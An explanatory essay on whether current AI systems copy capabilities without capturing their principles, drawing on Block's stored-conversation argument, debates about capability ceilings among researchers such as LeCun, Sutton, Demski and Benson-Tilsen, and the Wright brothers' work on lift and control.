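# Whether current AI systems imitate capabilities without capturing their underlying principles

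## What does it mean to imitate a capability without its underlying principle?

Deep learning is the method behind most current artificial intelligence, including the language models that answer questions and write computer programs. Engineers set up a neural network, which is in effect a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training program then changes these numbers bit by bit until the network's outputs are close to what the engineers want. The network's procedure for the task comes from this training rather than from the engineers, who generally cannot identify it by inspecting the parameters.

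Some researchers hold that neural networks copy the outward performance of intelligence but miss the process that produces it, so their progress will stop at some level. Others reply that training forces the networks to develop real processes, or that a different process can produce the same results. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) describes two entrenched camps, optimists and pessimists, whose disagreement about what these systems can do rests on an older one about how they work.

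The *mechanism* of a system is the internal process by which it produces its outputs. The *underlying principle* of a task is the compact rule or process that generates correct behaviour in all cases, including ones new to the system. A *rule of thumb*, or heuristic, is a shortcut that gives the right answer in some range of cases and fails outside it. A system imitates a capability without its underlying principle when it produces the right outputs over some range of cases by a mechanism that does not contain that principle. A *ceiling* is a level that a method cannot pass at any scale. The dispute about capability does not depend on whether a machine with the right mechanism would also be conscious.

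### How a language model is made

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The pieces need not make sense by themselves. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024), OpenAI's GPT-4 receives "metaphysics" as "met", "aph" and "ysics". Its predecessor, GPT-3, received the number 940 as one token but 941 as two, "9" and "41".

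In pretraining, the first stage of training, the training program takes a passage from a very large collection of text, and the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The program then adjusts the network's parameters to make the token the writer actually used slightly more probable. The average error is called the loss, and training lowers it over trillions of tokens. The largest version of Meta's Llama 2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens, and Google's PaLM 2 on 3.6 trillion. The result is a base model, which continues any text in the manner of the texts it was trained on. Pretraining is imitation in the plainest sense because it makes whatever the writer wrote more likely, even if it is wrong. If a web page contains the line "347 + 125 = 462", pretraining on that page makes the mistake more likely.

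Developers next fine-tune the model on human judgements. They usually begin by training the base model on example answers written by people, which is more imitation. Then people compare pairs of the model's own answers and pick the better one, a second network learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the language model towards answers that the second network scores highly. This step fits the model to people's preferences more than to their sentences, and the winning answer may be one that no person ever wrote. But the standard is still human approval, and a judge who does not check the arithmetic may well choose a wrong calculation over a correct one because it is laid out more neatly.

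In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums or code that must pass a set of tests. Training strengthens whatever led to an accepted attempt, so nobody has to supply a solution to copy. People still choose the problems and write the checks, and training starts from the pretrained parameters, but an answer is rewarded for being right rather than for resembling an existing one. How far this can take a model beyond human work is a large, separate question.

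The claim that an AI system "only imitates people" describes pretraining well, fine-tuning on judgements partly, and training against an automatic check poorly. All these stages score outputs and never directly reward the mechanism that produces them. A network that has found the principle therefore earns the same score as one that has found a good shortcut, wherever their answers agree.

### Three ways to add two numbers

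Addition shows how different the mechanisms behind identical answers can be, because here everybody knows the principle.

A machine that has to add any two numbers of up to three digits could store all the answers. There are 1,000 numbers from 0 to 999, so the lookup table needs 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 entries, or about half that if it treats 347 + 125 and 125 + 347 as one case. That fits on a very cheap memory chip, and the machine gets every stored sum right. But it can't add 1,000 + 1, because the table has no entry for it, just as a times table that stops at 12 × 12 can't give 13 × 12.

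For numbers of up to ten digits, the table needs 10¹⁰ × 10¹⁰ = 10²⁰ entries. A machine writing a billion entries per second would take about 3,200 years to finish. A model couldn't learn the table from its training text either. If every token of PaLM 2's training text had been a complete ten-digit sum, the text would have covered about one pair in 28 million.

Rules of thumb take up far less room than a list of sums. Suppose one rule is to add each column of digits separately, and another is to write only the last digit and add one to the tens when the units come to ten or more. Together they correctly give 472 for 347 + 125, even if nobody has listed that pair. They fail on 367 + 185 because the tens come to 15, which neither rule covers. Writing the column totals side by side gives 4,152 instead of 552. The two rules are right for about half of all pairs of numbers with up to three digits,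 but for less than one in a hundred pairs of ten-digit numbers, because nearly every such sum has a carry that the rules leave out.

Shortcuts can be much more accurate than that. For example, a shortcut could decide each carry by checking only the five columns to the right, and assume no carry if those five don't determine it. It would always be right for numbers of up to five digits. On random ten-digit numbers it would be wrong about once in 44,000 sums, when a carry has to travel more than five columns. A thousand random tests would very probably miss the fault, but the single sum 9,999,999,999 + 1 would reveal it.

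The carrying method taught in school uses the 100 sums of two single digits and one rule. You work from the right, write the last digit of each column's total, and carry any leftover 1 to the next column. For 367 + 185, the units make 12, so you write 2 and carry 1. The tens make 6 + 8 + 1 = 15, so you write 5 and carry 1. The hundreds make 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, so the answer is 552. The same rule works for any two whole numbers of any length.

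This method contains a small table, so a system that stores a lot may still have the rule. Mechanisms other than carrying in tens can also embody the principle. General-purpose computers normally add and carry in binary, and Gilestro's *The Mimicry Trap* reports that small networks trained on a form of addition that wraps around, like the hours on a clock, have arrived at a method built from trigonometry.

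### Ned Block's stored conversations

Someone who sees only three-digit answers cannot tell whether they came from the table, the five-column shortcut or the carrying method. The philosopher Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* takes this difficulty to its extreme. It argues against the view that intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. That view grew out of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

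In Block's thought experiment, a large team goes through every conversation that two parties could type in an hour, an enormous but finite number, and keeps those in which the second party's remarks make sense, perhaps by deciding what Block's Aunt Bertha would have answered. A machine stores these conversations. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that open with it, picks one at random and types the second line. When the judge responds, the machine narrows the search to conversations that open with those three lines and types the fourth, and so on until the hour is up.

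Block describes a machine that always replies sensibly but has, he writes, "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, someone on the team that built it thought of that pun beforehand. He compares it to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once and relays each one's moves to the other. The brilliance in Jones's games comes entirely from the grandmasters. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

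Block himself raises the obvious objection that the list would be too long to store. If 10¹⁵ twenty-word sentences make sense, and an hour-long conversation contains a hundred of them, the list runs to 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible. The view he attacks is a claim about what intelligence is, and a single coherent counterexample is enough to refute it.

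That answer works against a definition, but it is much less help to someone who wants to know what a real machine is doing. For that question, the table's size is evidence against lookup. Gilestro argues that any buildable system that passed a rigorous enough test would have to be doing something more interesting than lookup. The language model Llama 3.1 70B takes up about 140 gigabytes, and Gilestro puts its training text at 4 to 15 terabytes, roughly 30 to 100 times as much, so the model cannot be a store of everything it was trained on. In the addition example, even at one byte per sum, a file of that size would hold the sums for only about one in 700 million pairs of ten-digit numbers, so a model of that size that got random ten-digit sums right would have to be working them out somehow.

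The word "somehow" in that sentence leaves a lot open. The size argument excludes a complete table, but it leaves room for memorising particular passages and test questions, as Gilestro grants. Millière and Buckner point to experiments in which networks memorised millions of examples with random labels, where there was no principle to find. More importantly, the size argument does not exclude rules of thumb, since one like the five-column shortcut would fit in a few lines of code.

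Millière and Buckner suggest treating Block's machine as a null hypothesis that evidence must rule out before anyone credits a language model with more. They think the evidence does rule it out, because the models can blend patterns from their training text into new outputs. That seems the right use for the thought experiment, as long as nobody takes ruling out a lookup table as proof that a model has captured the underlying principle.

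One weakness of Block's machine is that it runs out of lines when the hour is over, much as the three-digit table runs out at 999. Block replies that people run out too, since they die, and that his programmers could prepare for a test of any fixed length. A later article, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, also disputes Block's argument, on the grounds that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, bears on its lack of intelligence. If so, the mistake would be to judge intelligence from too little behaviour, and a wide enough range of tests could in principle settle whether a machine has it.

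Block thought that a being could be intelligent without a humanlike mechanism. If Martians traded with us and wrote for our journals, he says, it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that they were intelligent just because their psychological workings turned out to be quite different from ours. His argument rules out one kind of process without requiring any other in particular. He also admits that he cannot say much about the "richness" his machine lacks, so the argument does not settle whether a trained network is intelligent. Unlike his machine, such a network is plainly not a list of conversations, but it is also not obviously a mind like ours.

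### Performance and competence

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, has been making a more practical complaint for years. When people hear that a machine has done some task, they assume it has the general competence of a person who can do that task. The inference is usually safe with people, because someone who has one skill tends to have related ones, but a machine may be able to do the task and nothing related to it. *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence* repeats this warning from his earlier essay on mistaken predictions about AI.

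Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, gives the example of a program that could label a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy. A person who can do that also knows how a baby is put together. The program might label a grotesque collage of baby parts "baby", and it could not tell a robot where to hold the bottle. Some of these limits are dated, since by 2024 Millière and Buckner could describe systems that answer advanced questions about pictures. But people still mistakenly infer competence from performance, and robots are a more recent example. Humanoid robots dance and somersault in videos, but Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, says that they have practised each stunt for exactly the floor and walls in the shot. A four-year-old, by contrast, can walk into a strange house and open a door with a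 kind of handle the child has never seen.

Brooks sometimes makes claims that conflict with his own warning. In the post on his three laws, he says that language models cannot reason at all because they are not doing what people do when they reason. But if the way abilities go together in people is a bad guide to what machines can do, it is also a bad guide to what they cannot do. A machine may do something without doing it the human way, and it may excel at tasks most adults cannot do even if it fumbles tasks any child can do. Millière and Buckner note that models of GPT-4's generation could already solve many difficult mathematical problems.

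A system can also fail because it misuses a correct representation, so a wrong answer does not by itself show that the principle is missing. Yetman imagines a traveller who has an accurate map of Toronto but reliably gets lost because they line up the compass rose the wrong way round.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

People who call current AI an imitation often make three claims at once. The system claim is that the AI lacks the underlying principle. The builder claim is that the people who built it don't know the principle. The ceiling claim is that either lack limits how capable the AI can become. Separating them helps because any one can be true while the others are false.

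The complete three-digit table was made by a programmer who can add. The system claim is true because the table contains no rule for addition, but the builder claim is false because the programmer knows how to add. The ceiling claim is also false if the task is limited to adding two numbers of up to three digits, because the table gets all million sums right.

Parents raise children to speak grammatically, although hardly any parent could write the grammar down. If parents count as builders, then the builders don't know the rules, but the child still has them and may end up speaking better than the parents do. Block similarly argues that if engineers equip a machine with general ways of learning and solving problems, the intelligence it then shows is its own, just as our intelligence is our own even though our parents had a great deal to do with it. People who train a network are building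 something they cannot specify, so their ignorance does not settle what the network contains.

A pocket calculator is the remaining case. Its designers knew the rule for addition and wired it into the chip, so the system claim and the builder claim are both false. The ceiling claim is still true, because it is about what would happen if the rule were missing. Designers who did not know the rule could not have wired it in, and a chip that stored a table of sums instead would run out of room after a few more digits.

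The system claim also depends on what counts as the system. Gilestro complains that "LLM" (large language model) is used for everything from a base model to a finished product with tools and memory attached. A language model that passes ten-digit sums to a calculator program will get them right even if the model itself lacks the principle of addition. The model and calculator together have that principle, and forecasts about what AI will be able to do are usually about the combined system.

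Even where imitating a capability without its underlying principle limits performance, that limit can be well above the best human performance. In chess, the principle in the strict sense is to follow every line of play to the end and choose the move with the best guaranteed result. No computer can finish that search, so programs follow the lines part of the way and score the positions they reach by rules of thumb, which leaves their play imperfect. Brooks said in 2015 that such programs had nowhere near human competence at chess, since they could not explain a move or teach a pupil. He also said that dozens of them, running on laptops, had higher rankings than any human had ever achieved.

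## Why might systems trained on human examples hit a ceiling?

The argument for a ceiling has several authors, who disagree about a good deal else. Put together at its strongest, it runs like this:

1. Many different programs fit any finite set of examples, so training can make a network fit its data without giving it the underlying principle that produced the data.
2. A system that learns by copying what people have produced can do no better than what people have produced.
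3. A mind that could do better needs many ideas about how to learn and think. Evolution found those ideas, AI researchers have found few of them, and human writing does not contain them.
4. Systems trained on human examples will therefore stop at some level, however far developers scale them, until somebody finds the missing ideas.

The point about fit supports the system claim, that the AI lacks the underlying principle. The point about missing ideas is a version of the builder claim. The limit on copying is supposed to turn these shortcomings into a ceiling, because a system that only copies cannot make up for what it lacks.

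### Many programs fit the same data

In *Epicycles All The Way Down*, Rohit Krishnan describes trying to learn poker from results alone, without calculating the odds. He developed decent betting habits but didn't win much money, and he improved only when he added explicit calculation to his hunches. He thinks language models are in a similar position. They are trained on patterns, meaning recorded behaviour, and have to infer the generator, his word for the underlying principle. Infinitely many programs can produce the same finite pattern, because you can always make a program longer without changing its output.

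That count proves little by itself, because many of the longer programs are the short one with useless steps added, and they behave identically on new cases. The problem is programs that agree on the examples but differ on other inputs. If a training text contained only sums of up to five digits, the five-column shortcut for addition would fit it as well as the carrying method, and a billion more sums of that size would not distinguish between them.

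Krishnan suggests that Gold's theorem might make the worry precise. In 1967 E. Mark Gold studied a learner that sees an endless stream of sentences from an unknown language, where a language is a set of strings. The stream eventually includes every sentence in the language, in any order and possibly with repeats, and never includes a string from outside it. After each sentence the learner guesses a grammar. It succeeds if it eventually guesses a correct grammar and never changes its guess again. Gold proved that no learner can succeed on every language in a class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one.

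Numbers can stand in for sentences. Suppose the unknown set is either some finite set of even numbers or all the even numbers. If the learner sees only 2, repeatedly, the answer might be {2}, so a successful learner must at some point guess {2}. Suppose it then sees 4 until it guesses {2, 4}, then 6 until it guesses {2, 4, 6}, and so on forever. The learner will see every even number, so the right answer is all the even numbers, but it will keep changing its guess and never settle on that answer. A learner that guesses all the even numbers early and never changes its guess will be wrong if the set is {2, 4}.

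The theorem applies to every learner, including people, so it can't show that networks lack something people have. Children learn languages, presumably because they don't treat every conceivable set of sentences as a possible language, or because they have evidence besides the sentences they hear. Networks may get around the theorem's limit in the same ways. Krishnan notes that they favour some solutions over others, and that practice at reasoning supplies negative examples, which Gold's learner never gets. Gold's proof also presents sentences in an order designed to mislead the learner. If sentences are sampled at random, a learner can treat the long absence of a sentence as evidence that it isn't in the language. James Horning proved in 1969 that this is enough to learn a standard family of grammars that attach probabilities to their rules. Finally, Gold required the learner's guess to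 be exactly right, but a system can be useful when it is only nearly right.

The theorem removes a guarantee but doesn't limit performance. The premise about fit still holds because it requires only that there be no guarantee, but it doesn't establish how often networks find the underlying principle in practice. Krishnan thinks they sometimes do when the data are varied enough, but that this is neither the easy nor the usual outcome. He doubts that scale alone will change that.

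### Copies and their originals

A network that perfectly reproduced its training text would also reproduce the gaps and mistakes in it. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen used this idea to challenge an argument for continued progress in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a written debate with Abram Demski; both are researchers concerned with the risks of AI. Demski roughly estimated that OpenAI's GPT-1 wrote like an elementary-school pupil in 2018, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus like a graduate student in 2024. He argued that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around the human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that a stop somewhere in the human range would be no coincidence, because the models learn from data that people made. Demski agreed that this defeated the argument as he had put it.

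### Ideas that evolution found

Benson-Tilsen thinks a strong mind depends on many algorithmic ideas about how to learn, form concepts and steer thought. Evolution produced them through an enormous search that tested how well whole animals did over their whole lives. A genetic change to brain development can therefore spread even if it only helps twenty years later. AI training mostly scores performance on short tasks with clear results, so he expects it to produce systems that are oddly strong at such tasks and weak elsewhere.

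He doesn't think a network can pick up these ideas from text, because people rarely write them down. Mathematicians publish the finished proof and leave out the false starts, the combinations they rejected within seconds, and the hunches behind those rejections. Most couldn't describe these even if they tried. George Pólya and Jacques Hadamard, who wrote about how mathematicians think, are exceptions.

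This rests on a distinction between two ways of getting an idea. You get an idea *originarily* if it arises in your own thinking, and non-originarily if, for example, you copy it from someone else. A pupil who works out for herself that adding up the odd numbers from 1 always gives a square gets the idea originarily, even though others had it long before her. Benson-Tilsen says children do most of their learning this way. They work out what a chair is largely by themselves and then attach the word "chair" to it. Language models and image generators mostly copy the concept from people. He thinks general intelligence requires the ability to get ideas originarily.

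He accepts that fluent conversation is evidence of surprisingly general ability, but he says people should also conclude that conversation needs less general intelligence than they had supposed. He is also unpersuaded by rising trends. If carriages had gone from one horse to two, four and then eight, it would be a mistake to predict a horse-drawn carriage that could pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become far more powerful, but only after people had invented several other technologies.

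Originariness is hard to test because the same answer can come from copying or from thought, which is also why Block's stored conversations are hard to detect. But in 2025 Benson-Tilsen predicted that over the next few years language models would probably not, on their own, do insightful science or produce many mathematical concepts as interesting as those of human mathematicians. He also doubted that they would match 2025 models with 300 times less training data. AI systems have since proved new theorems, which counts against the broad version of his view, though proving a theorem is not the same as inventing a concept.

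### What the sceptics think is missing

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, thinks language models lack an understanding of the physical world. A model can assign a probability to every possible next token because the number of tokens is limited. Nobody can do that for every possible next frame of a video, which contains many details that can't be predicted from the earlier frames. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses his alternative, which trains two networks together. An encoder turns the video into an abstract description that may leave details out, and a predictor predicts the next description from the current one. The ideal gas law also leaves out detail, since it gives a gas's pressure without tracking its molecules. The main difficulty is stopping the encoder from giving every input the same description, because the predictions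 would then always be correct but useless.

LeCun wants an AI system to learn a world model, an internal representation of the state of some domain and how that state changes. The system could then search for actions whose predicted results meet a goal. Cristian Dina reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) that LeCun regards large language models as a dead end and left Meta to pursue this approach at AMI Labs.

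Yann LeCun also argues from the amount of data. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) that he puts the public text on the internet at 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or roughly 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has received about the same amount through the optic nerve, at some two megabytes a second over about 16,000 waking hours. LeCun concludes that text alone will never produce human-level AI. The comparison is weakened by his own view that a good learner discards most sensory detail. The ceiling he describes is also narrower than "dead end" suggests, since he granted in October 2026 that predicting the next word works very well for programming and mathematics, as IT之家 reported in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*.

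Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, objects to relying on human examples. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that a language model learns what a person would say but not what happens as a result. He also said that it has no goal in the outside world that would make one action better than another. He wants agents that learn continually from the consequences of their own actions.

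The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks current systems lack explicit symbols and rules, like those that let a program apply "carry the 1" to any number. He would combine them with neural networks. Scott Alexander, in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, contrasts Marcus with LeCun, who thinks deep learning without language models may be enough.

Thane Ruthenis, in *A Bear Case* (2025), describes language models as competent only at problems whose solutions were in their training data and in a small neighbourhood around each. A model may therefore do one task and fail at a very similar one, even if any person who could do the first could do the second. It also loses track in long projects once they become complicated relative to the templates it has memorised. Ruthenis expects reinforcement learning to help mainly where answers are easy to check. He doesn't name a replacement for the present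 design, but thinks one could come from changing it slightly or from starting with something quite different, and he guesses that few insights remain to be found.

A weakness in Ruthenis's account is that outsiders seldom know exactly what is in the training data. Anyone who infers from a model's success that the solution must have been there makes the claim impossible to refute. Ruthenis does name one development that might invalidate his other predictions, AI solving mathematics.

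These four disagree about what is missing. Sutton's best-known essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), warns against building human knowledge into AI systems, and critics of hybrid designs like Marcus's often cite it. LeCun would still train networks by prediction but change what they predict, whereas Sutton objects to a learner that has no goal. At most one of them can be right about what matters most, and all four might be wrong.

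### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, disputes the idea that learning from human text limits a system to human ability. Pretraining rewards a network for predicting text, and predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. Suppose each line of a list gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. The writer picks 83 and 97, multiplies them and writes "8051, 83, 97", but the predictor is given 8051 first and has to factor it. If the primes are hundreds of digits long, a computer can multiply them in an instant, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to factor the product.

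Ordinary text contains milder versions of the same problem. In a scientific paper, the methods come before the results. The researchers only had to run the experiment and report what happened, but a predictor must anticipate the results from the methods. Similarly, someone who writes "347 + 125 = 462" has forgotten to carry a 1, which takes no skill. To predict that mistake, a predictor needs to know how addition works and how this writer tends to get it wrong. Yudkowsky compares such a predictor to an actress who convincingly plays a blunderer without being one.

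In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander argues that "next-token predictor" describes the task a network was trained on without specifying the mechanism that does the predicting. At that level of description, he argues, people are also predictors of what they will see and hear next.

Some readers who accepted Yudkowsky's conclusion disputed his reasoning. He had written that the training task is harder than being a human, and one critic objected that being a human doesn't stop at human ability either, since more intelligent people do it better. A defender replied that Yudkowsky meant only that the training task leaves room above human performance, as almost any task does, including chess and calculating the digits of pi, and Yudkowsky confirmed this. One reader who expects language models to be a dead end still thought the post made a valid point. These views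 are compatible because training can reward an ability, such as factoring enormous numbers, without giving the network any way to acquire it.

A model that surpasses the people who wrote its training text may also not show it in its output. A perfect predictor asked to continue an average student's essay writes what an average student would write next. Its greater ability shows only when the prompt calls for something the writer knew and the reader doesn't, such as the factors of 8051. Yudkowsky's argument therefore refutes the idea that training on prediction stops rewarding improvement once a model matches the people who wrote the text. But pretraining alone still has a weaker limit, because much of what such a model produces will resemble what people already write.

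### How later training moves the limit

Demski accepts that human data limits pretraining, but he argues that each later stage of training replaces that limit with a higher one. A base model can at best match what people can produce in large quantities by any means. Training on human judgements raises the limit to what people can recognise as better, and most of us can recognise a better novel than we could write. In practice this second limit is lower, because hurried judges make poor choices and the network trained to predict their choices makes mistakes.

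Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards moves the limit again, to roughly what people can test, which can be far beyond what they can do themselves. The premise about copying no longer applies, because training rewards a correct solution even if nobody has written one like it. The premise still applies where nobody can build a reliable check, which is why Ruthenis and Demski disagree mainly about how far skills learned on checkable problems transfer to other problems.

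Demski also asks how far a system could get from existing human knowledge alone. The *deductive closure* of that knowledge is everything that follows from what people already know. He takes the phrase from a participant in an earlier live debate. If one paper reports that a drug thins the blood and another that thick blood worsens a disease, the closure includes the suggestion that the drug might help, even if nobody has read both papers. The *inductive closure* adds generalisations that the known cases support, then everything that follows from those generalisations, then further generalisations, and so on.

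He cites an experiment by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues as evidence that models can take the inductive step. They trained a language model on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, and it could sometimes write out the code for that function. Benson-Tilsen instead thinks the model attached a new label to pieces it already had, much as a child who already knows what a chair is learns the word, and that forming the pieces is the important part.

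The closures are such high limits that they are less informative than they first appear. Perfect chess is in the deductive closure of the game's few rules, yet no computer can play it. What a system can reach depends on how well it chooses which combinations to try, and one that chooses by rules of thumb may never get near most of what follows from its knowledge. Demski conceded that the models he had tried fell well short. They explained textbook mathematics flawlessly but made basic mistakes when he asked them to apply it in a slightly new way, like students who had memorised the book without doing the exercises. He suspected that training had biased them too strongly towards giving an answer, and he expected better training or larger models to help.

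The replies about prediction and later training do little to weaken the premise that a system can fit its examples without capturing the principles behind them, because every stage of training still scores only outputs. But harder and more varied problems leave fewer shortcuts that work, and developers can keep adding such problems.

### Fixing flaws one at a time

Mateusz, another participant in the live debate, objected that Demski was proposing fixes for language models' flaws one at a time. An optimist can think of a fix for each flaw somebody names, Mateusz argued, but there will always be another that nobody has thought of yet. On this view, anyone who expects very capable AI soon needs a general theory of intelligence that covers all the flaws in advance.

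Demski replied that the comparison comes from AI safety, where a single missed problem could be fatal. Researchers who are trying to make AI more capable can miss problems repeatedly and try again. They also don't have to fix everything themselves, because if models become good enough at programming and research, the models can help fix the rest.

This is a good answer to the demand for a theory, and it weakens the builder claim. People often get things to work before they understand them. But retries help only if failures are visible and repairs carry over to untested cases. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun describes the opposite situation, in which experts correct answers to common questions one by one and an endless supply of rare questions remains. Whether AI development is more like Demski's picture or LeCun's depends on how much each repair generalises, which the argument from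 retries doesn't establish.

Benson-Tilsen replied that the game might produce systems that do more and more tasks without becoming any more creative. He thinks most researchers never have the kind of idea that matters, and a few have one in a lifetime, so more free time wouldn't bring ten times as many. Demski thinks the bottleneck is often carrying ideas out. A professor's plan for a whole cognitive system can take thirty years and several generations of graduate students to build. If AI cut that to a few weeks, researchers could quickly find out which of the many existing ideas work. He also suspects that people redefine "creative" to mean whatever AI can't yet do.

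They ended by comparing AI progress to water rising behind a dam. Demski thought it might soon overflow. Benson-Tilsen said the water came from another dam upstream, the stock of human data, which developers had now opened completely, so the recent rate of progress was a poor guide to the future. Demski answered that this flood could burst a further dam once models could gather and combine every published idea about AI. He still lowered his estimate of the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2030 from about 50% to about 30%. After the exchange, it remains a serious possibility that important ideas are missing, but neither of them showed how many are missing or how hard they are to find.

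Alexander grants the sceptics that number but argues that it need not mean a long delay. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that things tend to last about as long again as they have already lasted. In one version, something that has lasted *t* years has a *t*/(*t* + *x*) chance of lasting at least *x* more. Researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, nine years ago, so the rule gives a 50% chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, it gives a 25% chance within about five years. These estimates are weak evidence, since each applies a crude rule to a single interval. But Alexander is right that even a real ceiling on one method limits AI only until someone finds a better one.

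## What does the history of flight show?

Both sides of the dispute about AI use aircraft as an analogy. Optimists point out that an aeroplane flies without flapping, so a machine might think without working like a brain. Sceptics answer that no aeroplane, however good, will ever reach the Moon. These comparisons are usually only a sentence or two long. The history behind them is more complicated, and some of it supports the other side's argument.

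### From flapping to gliding

For centuries, many designers of flying machines copied the flapping wings of birds. Leonardo da Vinci drew several such machines, called ornithopters, that the pilot would power with arms and legs. Human muscle is too weak for this. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), an essay on forecasting AI, Daniel Kokotajlo estimates that human muscle, even at peak effort, delivers only about a tenth as much power for its weight as bird muscle. Flapping is also hard to analyse, because the same motion holds the bird up and drives it forward.

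In 1799 the English landowner George Cayley sketched an aircraft that separated lift from propulsion, with a fixed wing to hold it up and paddles to push it along. Later designers replaced the paddles with propellers or jets, and most aeroplanes still follow the same plan.

Cayley gave up flapping in his design but kept the bird's underlying principle. Like a gliding gull's wing, an aeroplane's wing meets the air at a slight angle and pushes it downwards, and the air pushes back, which holds the aeroplane up. An aeroplane is therefore like a computer that adds in binary, using a different mechanism from the one taught in school, rather than like a table of stored sums. Aeroplanes show that a different mechanism can do the same work, but they don't show that a machine can work without the principle. The early flapping machines are a better example of imitation without the principle, since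 their designers copied the visible motion and got too little lift from it.

In the 1890s, the German engineer Otto Lilienthal studied fixed wings by making about two thousand glides from hilltops, a few of them longer than 1,000 feet. He hung from the wings and kept his balance by shifting his body. He died after a fall in 1896. Wilbur Wright (1901), in *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, estimated that Lilienthal had spent only five hours gliding in five years, and remarked that nobody would think a cyclist safe in a crowded street after so little practice.

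Wilbur Wright, who ran a bicycle shop with his brother Orville, told a society of engineers two years before the brothers' first powered flight that wings and engines were largely solved problems, but balance and steering were not. An 8,000-pound machine had already lifted itself off the ground, but nobody could control it. Wright was correct about control, but he soon found that he had been too confident about wings.

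### The Wrights' wind tunnel

The brothers calculated how large a wing they needed with a formula that NASA writes, in slightly different symbols, as L = k × V² × A × c. L is the lift in pounds, V the speed in miles per hour and A the wing area in square feet. Smeaton's coefficient, k, is the force in pounds on a flat plate of one square foot that moves face-on through the air at one mile per hour. The lift coefficient, c, is the ratio of the lift of a particular wing at a particular angle to the force on a flat plate of the same area.

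The force on such a plate is tiny and hard to measure, and NASA reports that published values of k ranged from 0.0027 to 0.005. Lilienthal used 0.005, which the engineer John Smeaton had published long before. The Wrights also used that value, and took their lift coefficients from Lilienthal's data.

They designed their 1901 glider to lift 250 pounds, including the pilot, in a wind of 15 miles per hour. It could barely lift its own 100 pounds. By the brothers' measurements, it produced about a third of the lift that the formula predicted. Their flight data suggested that k was really about 0.0033, which is very close to the modern value. NASA derives that value from the modern formula for drag:

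k = ½ × 1.28 × 0.00237 × (88/60)² ≈ 0.0033

Here 1.28 is the measured drag coefficient of a flat plate, 0.00237 is the density of air in slugs per cubic foot, and 88/60 converts miles per hour into feet per second.

The correction was too small to explain the failure. Replacing 0.005 with 0.0033 reduces the predicted lift to about two thirds of the original figure, but the glider had produced only one third. The brothers suspected that Lilienthal's lift coefficients accounted for the remaining factor of about two.

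The Wright brothers first attached a small wing and a flat plate to a bicycle wheel, mounted the wheel on a bicycle's handlebars and rode it through Dayton. The wing's lift was much lower than Lilienthal's data predicted, but conditions on a street were hard to control. So they built a wind tunnel, a box with a fan that blew air through it. Inside they put a balance that compared the lift of a model wing with the drag of a flat plate. If the wing and plate have equal areas, the lift is k × V² × A × c and the drag is k × V² × A. Dividing the lift by the drag leaves c, the lift coefficient, so the brothers could measure it without knowing k, as NASA explains.

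According to NASA, the Wrights tried between 100 and 200 small steel models that autumn, then studied about thirty of the best in detail, changing one feature at a time. Lilienthal's numbers proved correct for wings shaped like his, but they didn't apply to the Wrights' wings, which had a different outline and proportions. His table was in effect a rule of thumb. It was reliable for the shape he had measured, but readers couldn't tell from it how far beyond that shape they could trust it.

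### Control about three axes

An aircraft can turn in three ways. It pitches when its nose goes up or down, yaws when its nose swings left or right, and rolls when one wing rises and the other drops. Lilienthal controlled these motions by shifting his weight, a method Wright thought too slow and too weak.

On the Wrights' gliders, a small surface in front of the wings controlled pitch. To control roll, the pilot twisted the wings so that one side met the air at a steeper angle and rose. The brothers did borrow this method from birds, as Wilbur had seen buzzards twist their wingtips to recover from gusts. But they could state the principle behind it, that unequal angles give unequal lift, and they applied it with wires and cloth.

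Twisting the wings also increased the drag on the rising side, which could swing the nose the wrong way in a turn, so in 1902 the brothers added a movable rudder to control yaw. The 1902 glider, with wings designed from their own data, overcame the problems of the previous two years. On 17 December 1903 they flew a powered version four times, with the longest flight lasting 59 seconds.

### Flying before the theory was complete

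The Wright brothers had a formula with carefully measured numbers in it, but no theory from which anyone could calculate a wing's lift from its shape. The formula was also less general than it looked, because the force on a flat plate depends on the density of the air, so its coefficient k should have a different value at every altitude. NASA notes that the early Wright machines could not climb high enough for this to matter.

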